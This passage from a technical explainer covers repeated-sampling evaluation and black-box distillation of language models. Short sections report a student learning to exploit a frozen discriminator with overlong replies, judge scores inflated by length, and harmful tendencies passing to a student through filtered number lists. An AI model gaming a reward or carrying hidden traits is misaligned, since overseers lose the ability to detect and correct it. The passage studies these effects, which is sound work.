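The forecast depends on questions with a p too small to measure, and a model may be unable to answer some questions at all. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported a test of GPT-5 on very hard maths problems. Epoch AI picked ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved in 32 attempts and ran it 100 more times on each, without a single success. If each problem had a p of 0.01, 100 attempts would fail on any given one 37% of the time, but would fail on all ten only about once in 23,000 tests. This limit applied to the models of that time. GPT-5.4 later solved problems in the hardest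 tier that no earlier model had solved, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

### What current reasoning models gain

Today's reasoning models start from higher accuracy, and a few samples bring modest gains. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled three open reasoning models 16 times on each of 150 competition maths questions. The majority vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples contained the correct answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

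They then tested ways to overrule the vote with eight further responses. Having the same model write programs to compute the answer worked better than having it reason again, which rarely changed the answer. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree on a different answer to overrule the vote, this corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 and introduced 0.7. A program that runs can still solve the wrong problem. Adding eight answers from a stronger model also corrected errors, but for the weakest of the three models, a vote over those eight answers alone was more accurate than the combination.

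Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark is called SELF-POT, held the samples fixed and changed only the selection rule. Five low-cost reasoning models each wrote three programs for 100 programming tasks:

| Selection rule | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The same model judges the three programs | 376 |
| The same, but take the first program if the judge returns no usable choice | 437 |
| Most public example tests passed | 453 |
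| At least one of the three is correct | 457 |

Most of the judge's losses came from missing or unusable replies rather than bad judgement. Testing answers against the public examples that come with the task recovered nearly all of the coverage and saved 12% to 49% of the cost, because the user didn't pay for a judge. In maths, where no such tests exist, judging gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and voting gave 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

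### More samples, longer reasoning or a better model?

A user can spend the same money on several short attempts or one long one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without reasoning to one attempt with reasoning on three coding benchmarks, using public tests to select among the eight. On MBPP+, accuracy was nearly equal, and the eight short attempts took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single long attempt was 1.3 percentage points more accurate and faster. On LiveCodeBench, the short attempts were 1.3 points more accurate for similar time and energy.

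Another option is to show the model its previous answer and ask it to try again. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent samples did better than these sequential attempts on competition maths and coding when both methods produced the same number of solutions. Selecting among the sequential answers narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Longer prompts weren't the main cause of the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code hardly affected accuracy.

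The approaches differed most in the variety of their answers. Models that saw an earlier answer tended to repeat it, sometimes word for word, and used fewer tokens for reasoning. Independent samples therefore used more computation per solution, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better when both use the same amount.

The third option is to pay for a stronger model. Yang and colleagues counted every call, including the judge's, on 60 maths problems:

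| Method | Correct out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, vote over three | 50 | $0.144 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and a judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

At these peak prices, sampling the cheaper model cost more than using Opus and gave fewer correct answers. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, the vote costs $0.072 and the judge $0.088, so both are cheaper than Opus, but they are still less accurate.

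This is the opposite of what Brown and colleagues found in 2024, when five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 and one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the DeepSeek figure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, with no step to select the correct attempt. The Claude model also cost more than ten times as much per attempt as DeepSeek, while in SELF-POT one Opus answer cost only about twice as much as one Flash answer.

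### Does coverage show ability or luck?

Joshi and colleagues also argue that greedy tests can miss abilities that are still developing. If B's probability in the running example rose from 0.10 to 0.45 over several model versions while A stayed at 0.50, a greedy test would score every version as wrong, but repeated samples would show the steady improvement.

A gap between greedy accuracy and coverage proves that the model can produce correct answers its default output misses, but it may be guessing them rather than working them out. Random guessing among four options gives a coverage of 94% after ten attempts, so the 97% in the running example is almost no evidence of ability. When questions have more possible answers, guessing still reaches high coverage but needs more attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses include it 63% of the time. Brown and colleagues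 report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, raised its coverage on MATH from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many of those successes were probably guesses, since many answers in MATH are short numbers.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) objects in general terms that one correct answer earns full credit and that maths benchmarks usually don't assess the reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, which limits the effect on open-ended questions but doesn't help with questions that have four options.

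Inspecting the reasoning gives more direct evidence of whether correct answers are lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, and found over 90% of them valid. On problems the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. This suggests that rare successes on school maths mostly come from valid reasoning, but the 15 chains came from only five problems.

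*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses CoT-Pass@K, which applies the pass@k formula but counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If 3 of 10 samples have correct answers but only one of those has sound reasoning, pass@5 is 0.92 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

The difficulty is that grading thousands of chains of reasoning requires a model as judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into chains and found that the judges mostly responded to whether the chain agreed with the final answer and did not reliably detect wrong steps. Changing the token limit moved pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points, while the difference between the two measures stayed at zero.

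Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed in formal proofs, because the proof checker verifies every step. Brown and colleagues found that with enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more statements than GPT-4o did with one attempt at each. This is stronger evidence of an ability that the default output doesn't show than a similar gain on short-answer questions would be.

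## Training a student on the model's outputs and what the student reveals

Every method so far queries the model whose scores the user wants to know. In distillation, the user also collects that model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. The user can read every logit, weight and activation in the student. The student could therefore reveal information that the teacher's interface doesn't expose, but how much it reveals depends on what the training data contain.

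### Matching probabilities and matching text

Someone who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on them directly. If q_k is the teacher's probability for token k and p_k is the student's, the loss at one position is

L_full = - sum_k q_k log(p_k)

Training changes the student's weights to reduce this loss, which is lowest when p equals q. In the running example, a student that gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that matches the teacher has a loss of 1.14. The difference is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the first student's.

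With text alone, the user sees a single token y, and the loss is

L_text = - log(p_y)

If the teacher samples at random, y is token k with probability q_k, so L_text averages to L_full over many samples. If the teacher decodes greedily, y is always A, and the loss keeps falling as p_A approaches 1.

A single training step shows the difference. Each step moves the student's logit for token k in proportion to the target for k minus p_k, where the target is q_k in the first case and 1 or 0 in the second. Suppose the student already matches the teacher exactly:

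| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy answer, A | +0.50 | -0.30 | -0.15 | -0.05 |
| One random sample, B | -0.50 | +0.70 | -0.15 | -0.05 |
| Average over many random samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a teacher gives the answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, its greedy answer is always A. Repeated training on greedy answers therefore pushes the student's probability for A towards 1, even if the student already matched the teacher. The loss depends only on the student's probability for A, so it contains no information about the order of B, C and D. Training on many random samples from the teacher moves the student towards all four probabilities, apart from sampling error.

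The student learns the probabilities after decoding, so it also picks up the effects of the teacher's temperature and of any cut-off.

### Graded confidence from greedy answers

A student trained only on greedy answers can still report a probability of 0.7. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 versions of one question, and the teacher answers A to 700 of them and B to 300. If the student can't tell the versions apart, it must give A the same probability p every time. Its average loss is

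-0.7 log(p) - 0.3 log(1 - p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. That number is the teacher's agreement rate across versions of the question, the same quantity that rephrasing measures, and it has the same unknown noise scale.

A more flexible student might learn which versions lead to A and give A a probability close to 0 or 1 for each. Both students were trained on the same data, but their predictions for a new prompt also depend on which earlier prompts they treat as similar, how long the user trained them, and whether the training penalised large weights.

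The teacher's level of confidence cannot be recovered from a student trained only on the teacher's greedy outputs. Multiplying all the teacher's logits by 5 makes it more confident but doesn't change its greedy text, so the training set and the resulting student are identical. The student's confidence may still rank prompts usefully, since a value near 0.5 suggests that the teacher's answer changed among similar prompts.

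### Sequence-level distillation

For longer outputs, matching the teacher's probabilities at every position still leaves the question of which text comes before each position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. For a source sentence s and a translation t, that loss is

L_seq = - sum_t q(t | s) log p(t | s)

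The sum has far too many terms to calculate, so they replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable translation, or the best one that beam search could find. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the teacher.
2. Run beam search with the teacher on every source sentence in the training set.
3. Train the student on the resulting translations as if people had written them.

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as ordinary distillation over whole sentences as the temperature approaches 0. This is the greedy case from the running example, applied to sentences.

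The approximation keeps only the teacher's top translation, which had on average 1.3% of the probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Keeping the top five would have raised these shares to 2.8% and 3.8%. Kim and Rush note that sampling from the teacher would estimate the full loss, but the single best translation worked well in practice.

The best distilled translator ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. It also scored higher than the same small model trained without distillation, by 4.2 BLEU points with greedy decoding and 1.7 with beam search. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. The gain was probably larger with greedy decoding because a student trained on one translation per sentence concentrates its probability on fewer continuations, so always taking the top token reduces quality less.

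A user can get a useful copy of a teacher model without recovering its probabilities. Users today usually distil a closed model by fine-tuning a student on the teacher's replies. They usually have to accept one sampled reply per prompt because commercial services don't offer beam search.

### A discriminator as the reward

A known weakness of fine-tuning on a teacher's text is that the student learns to predict each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. A developer can address this by letting the student write and using the teacher's probabilities to score each token, but can't compute these scores with only the teacher's text.

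Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a substitute for it. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses a second network called a discriminator, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score D. Its loss is

L_D = - log sigma(D(teacher's reply) - D(student's reply))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the teacher's reply as the winner of every comparison. Training runs as follows:

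1. Collect one teacher reply per prompt.
2. Fine-tune the student on these replies for one pass through the data, and train the discriminator on the same prompts.
3. Have the student write eight replies to a prompt and score each with the discriminator.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.
5. Update the discriminator on the student's new replies, and return to step 3.

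Regular updates to the discriminator are essential. A student trained against a frozen discriminator learned within about 300 training steps to exploit it with replies of up to 1,300 tokens. With regular updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o then rated each student's replies against its own. A score of 50 means that the two got equal ratings:

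| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on text | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. SODA is a later method, described below. On three other sets of prompts, ordinary fine-tuning helped little and sometimes hurt, while GAD improved every student. People who compared replies side by side also preferred GAD. In almost all match-ups, it won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30%.

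GAD doesn't make the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the discriminator scores A highest in the running example, the student gets the highest reward by always answering A. Retraining the discriminator should then lower A's score, but it may not restore the right proportions. In a toy test with ten possible outputs, the GAD student concentrated on one group of the teacher's outputs that it could reproduce, while the fine-tuned student spread its probability over all ten. Chi and colleagues see this concentration as an advantage for language models, and it may improve the quality of replies, but it is a defect when estimating the teacher's preferences.

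### What a judge's rating measures

The ratings in the table can't support the claim that a 14-billion-parameter student is comparable to GPT-5-Chat. Before distillation, the student scored 50.0, only 1.7 points below its teacher. On Vicuna, a set of 80 general questions, it was already slightly ahead, at 50.0 to 49.9. It is far more likely that the judge couldn't detect most of the difference between the models than that a small 2024 model had nearly caught up with GPT-5-Chat.

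After GAD, the student outscored its teacher on all four sets of prompts. A perfect imitation would have scored the same as the teacher, so the difference must come from something that raises the judge's scores and that the teacher does less of. It may be length, since the instructions to GPT-4o, the judge, mention the level of detail, and the 14B student's replies on the main test averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher. The ordinary fine-tuned student was rated lower than the GAD student but was closer to the teacher on surface measures, averaging 319 tokens and sharing more short word sequences with it.

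The researchers saved a version of each student every 50 steps for about 2,400 steps. They also chose which version to report by its GPT-4o score, subject to a limit on length. If they used the test prompts to choose, picking the best of dozens of versions raises the reported score somewhat.

### A cheaper variant with fixed comparisons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, drop the discriminator. They have the student answer every prompt once before training and pair each answer with the teacher's. After a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, they train the student to prefer the teacher's reply, y+, to its own old one, y-, with the loss

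L = - log sigma(β × [log(p(y+)/w(y+)) - log(p(y-)/w(y-))])

where p is the student being trained, w is a frozen copy from just after the fine-tuning, and β controls how far the student may move from that copy. They call the method semi-on-policy because it uses the student's own outputs but collects them only once.

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, by 0.9 points on average. For the 7B student, training took about 4 hours instead of 40 on the same eight GPUs. However, Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning GAD, so small differences in set-up could account for some of the 0.9 points. They also used the same judge, with the same weaknesses.

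The rejected answers have to come from the student. Replacing them with another model's answers lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and collecting new answers halfway through training also lowered it. The method assumes that the teacher's reply is always better than the student's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for large students that are nearly as good as the teacher.

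For one-token answers, the distribution that SODA aims at can be written down. Let b_k be the student's probability for answer k before any training. The data contain "A beats B" and "B beats A" in the ratio q_A × b_B to q_B × b_A, and the loss fits these odds when

p_k is proportional to w_k × (q_k / b_k)^(1/β)

Suppose the untrained student gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25, fine-tuning makes it match the teacher exactly, and β is 1. Then p_k is proportional to q_k squared, which gives 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. Preference training has moved the student from the teacher's distribution to the one the teacher would have at temperature 0.5. A smaller β would move it further from the teacher's. A SODA student's probabilities therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of the teacher's, even if its replies are better than those of a fine-tuned student.

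### Accuracy and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the student reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes. A benchmark score doesn't measure this, because a student can match the teacher's score while failing on different questions. If both get 80% of the questions right and never fail on the same one, they agree on only 60%, whereas a student with the same score that repeats all the teacher's wrong answers agrees on 100%.

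Even with full access to the teacher's probabilities, a student can match the teacher poorly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found large differences between teachers' and students' predictions, even when the student had enough capacity to match the teacher exactly. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of optimising the student.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, measures fidelity as a guessing game. An adversary sees replies from either the teacher or the student and guesses which model wrote them. Its advantage is

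advantage = |P(correct guess) - 1/2|

so 0 means that the adversary does no better than a coin toss, and 0.5 means that it is always right. The result applies only to the prompts, the number of queries and the kind of adversary in the test.

Hasan trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on a 3-billion-parameter teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts, did the same with a pair of Llama models, and tested both on 1,000 new prompts:

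| Measure on new prompts | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning to the teacher's reply | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Accuracy of a DistilBERT adversary | 0.778 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy of a RoBERTa adversary | 0.584 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.499 |

Distillation made the students harder to detect, but the result depends on which small text classifier is used as the adversary. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the Llama student, while DistilBERT still detected a difference.

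In another test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was shown a Qwen teacher's reply and a student's reply side by side and had to pick the teacher's. Its advantage fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 after. This counts only prompts where the judge picked the same reply in both orders, which were 64.4% of prompts before distillation and 53.4% after. Random guessing would give 50%, so after distillation the judge's choices barely depended on the replies. A stronger judge might detect much more. The differences this judge detected were mostly in style and format, coding, technical questions, and prompts with typos or noisy instructions.

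The Qwen student's decision to refuse or to answer with caution matched the teacher's on 86% to 88% of prompts, with no clear improvement between 500 and 4,000 training answers. Much of this agreement could be chance, since two unrelated models that each refused 10% of prompts would agree on 82%. The student's answers became closer in meaning to the teacher's with more data, although the first 500 answers accounted for about 60% of the total gain. Choosing prompts on which the teacher and student disagreed was no better overall than choosing them at random within each category.

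Hasan doesn't measure whether the student repeats the teacher's factual errors, which would be the clearest sign of copying. Such a test needs a baseline, because unrelated models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A student that matches its teacher's wrong answers at that rate may have learned none of them from it. The test should therefore compare the student with itself before distillation.

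### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such students, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated their replies as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training replies didn't cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

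Part of that conclusion still holds. GPT-4o's ratings have the same weakness as the crowd workers' ratings, because neither measures a reply's correctness the way a benchmark with known answers does.

Later work showed that training on text can transfer ability when the text includes the steps towards an answer. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's worked solutions solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 47.0% for the same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning text, whereas OpenAI and some other providers withhold their models' reasoning.

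Agents can also show whether a student has gained ability or only copied its teacher's style, because a task on a website succeeds or fails regardless of how the text is written. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to use a browser, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher. The student completed 1.0% of test tasks before this training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's actions alone raised this to 9.7%, and adding the teacher's written reasoning, plans and notes raised it to 29.8%. Most of the gain in ability therefore depended on the text around the actions.

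### Separating the teacher's decisions from its style

Ishmam and Marino then asked how much of the teacher's text the student needs to imitate. They measured how well the student could predict each token of that text. The actions were fairly predictable, but the reasoning was up to an order of magnitude less predictable on their measure. In ordinary fine-tuning, the least predictable tokens contribute most to the loss, so training mainly taught the student to copy the teacher's wording. The actions that corrected a failure made up only a few per cent of the loss.

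Their method, WebKD, has the teacher edit the student's failures:

1. Fine-tune the student on successful runs by the teacher.
2. Let the student attempt the training tasks, and save its failures.
3. Have the teacher find the earliest step that led to each failure.
4. Have the teacher rewrite the student's reasoning, notes and action from that step on, with examples of the student's own writing in the prompt.
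5. Train the student on the corrected runs, with more weight on the reasoning that affects its choice of action.

The same student completed the following shares of test tasks after training on different kinds of correction:

| Who decides and whose style | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Teacher edits, student's style | 41.1% |
| Teacher edits, teacher's style | 33.0% |
| Teacher edits, then the student rewrites them | 25.9% |
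| Student edits alone | 24.3% |
| Teacher takes over and finishes the task | 17.5% |

The teacher itself completed 70.9%. The gap of 8.1 points between the first two rows is about twice its standard error, so there is probably a real difference, but it could be much smaller than 8.1 points. The teacher wrote the two sets of edits separately, so the sets may differ in some decisions as well as in style. On live websites, every student completed less than 8% of tasks.

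These students do better at the task partly because they copy the teacher's prose less closely. That suits someone who wants a working agent, but someone studying the teacher gets reasoning text that is further from anything the teacher would have written by itself.

### Can the student's logits and gradients stand in for the teacher's?

A student's logits are a reasonable estimate of the teacher's margins only if the user trained it on random samples at a known temperature, with a loss whose minimum is the teacher's distribution, and on prompts similar to the one in question. Training on greedy answers fails the sampling condition, and GAD and SODA fail the loss condition. Even when all three conditions hold, the user should compare the student's probabilities with repeated samples from the teacher on prompts outside the training data.

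Gradients need more caution. A gradient measures how fast a logit changes as the input changes slightly, and explanation methods use it to find the words that matter most. Matching a function's values doesn't fix its slopes. Suppose a margin depends on a single number x, and the training data cover only whole numbers. The functions

m_1(x) = 0.5x

m_2(x) = 0.5x + 0.2 sin(2πx)

agree on all the data, but at every whole number the slope of the first is 0.5 and that of the second is 1.76. Text has the same problem, because a teacher can be queried only with actual words, while a gradient describes changes to a word's internal vector that correspond to no word.

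Similarly, Chlenski and colleagues found in their work on substitute models that separately trained models agreed much more on answers than on the effects of deleting a sentence. A student trained on the teacher's outputs might match the teacher more closely on these effects, but matching its answers alone wouldn't show that.

In WebKD, Ishmam and Marino decide how much weight to give each sentence of the reasoning from the teacher, GPT-5.5, by deleting it and measuring how much the student's probability of the corrected action falls. This score measures what the student relies on, so computing it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the sentence led GPT-5.5 to choose the action.

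The student is still useful for generating hypotheses. A user can run thousands of deletions on it using only computing time, pick the few with the largest effects, and repeat those on the teacher. The conclusion then depends on the teacher's responses, so if the student is a poor imitation, the user only wastes some queries.

### Do matching outputs imply matching internals?

In general they don't. A program can compute the same function in many ways, and nothing in the outputs reveals which one it uses. There is a partial exception for the last layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, consider models whose logit for token y is the product of a hidden vector f(x) and a token vector g(y). Earlier work proved that if two such models have the same hidden width, give identical probabilities for every input, and one of them uses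 every dimension of its hidden space, then

f(x) = A f'(x)

for some invertible matrix A. This is the same ambiguity that remained when researchers extracted a commercial model's last layer. Up to that matrix, the hidden vectors are identified. Any concept that a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) can read from one model's last layer, a probe can also read from the other's.

The theorem requires exact equality, which no student achieves. Nielsen and colleagues study what happens when the outputs are only close, and the result depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose the teacher gives B a probability of one in a million, the student gives it one in a trillion, and A gets the rest. The KL divergence is about 0.000013, which almost any test would treat as a perfect match, but the teacher's and student's margins differ by 13.8. With many small errors of this kind, the student's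 hidden vectors can be completely different from the teacher's even though the KL divergence is small.

Closeness in the logits themselves does guarantee similar hidden vectors. The paper also proves that a small KL divergence limits the squared distance between the logits, if no probability is below some minimum τ:

squared logit distance ≤ (4 log(τ)^2 / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 53 million. At that minimum, a KL divergence of 0.001 limits the squared distance only to 53,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

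Training a student on sampled text minimises the KL divergence from the teacher on average, while training on the logit distance requires access to the teacher's logits. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained on the logit distance kept more of the teacher's structure than students trained on the KL divergence. On one set of bird images, linear probes could separate visual attributes in the students trained on the logit distance but mostly failed in those trained on the KL divergence.

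In *SODA*, Chen and colleagues trained three copies of one Llama model on GPT-5-Chat's replies, using ordinary fine-tuning, GAD and SODA, and compared the copies' activations. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure as the original Llama model, the SODA student's last layer fell to 0.44, far below the other two. A measure of how much a few extreme activations dominate was 249 after ordinary fine-tuning, 73 after GAD and 12 after SODA. The three students can't all resemble GPT-5-Chat internally. But this doesn't cleanly show that models with equal behaviour can have different internals, because the students' outputs also differ and both measures can change under a linear map that leaves the outputs the same.

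If an experimenter finds a feature for caution or deception in a student, that alone does not support a claim about the teacher. The feature would also have to predict something about the teacher's behaviour that the experimenter can check.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student that starts from the same model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards. A tendency to give harmful answers also passed to the student through filtered data.

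The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't contain a hidden message that any reader could learn. The explanation lies in the shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher differs from the common starting point by a small step εv in its weights. On any input, its outputs then differ by about εJv, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same point and learns to match those outputs, using squared error, moves in the direction J^T(εJv). The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is

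v · J^T(εJv) = ε × |Jv|^2

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the overlap is zero, gets no push along it. If the student starts elsewhere, it has a different J, and the argument no longer holds. The proof covers one small step with fully visible outputs, so it makes the owl result plausible but doesn't prove that sampled text must have this effect over long training.

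Few outside users who distil a closed model can start from its original weights, so most can't count on this effect to bring the student's internals closer to the teacher's. If the two models do share an origin, as when a company fine-tunes one version of a model on another's output, the student may acquire traits that nobody would find by reading the training data or by testing the student only on the subject of that data.

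### Limits that providers set

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all place restrictions on using their models' outputs to develop competing models. The terms differ, so a developer has to read a provider's current terms before training a model on its outputs.

The restrictions led to open disputes in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling American models. The same month, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic and don't show how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. Measuring that would require comparing each model with a version trained without Claude's replies.
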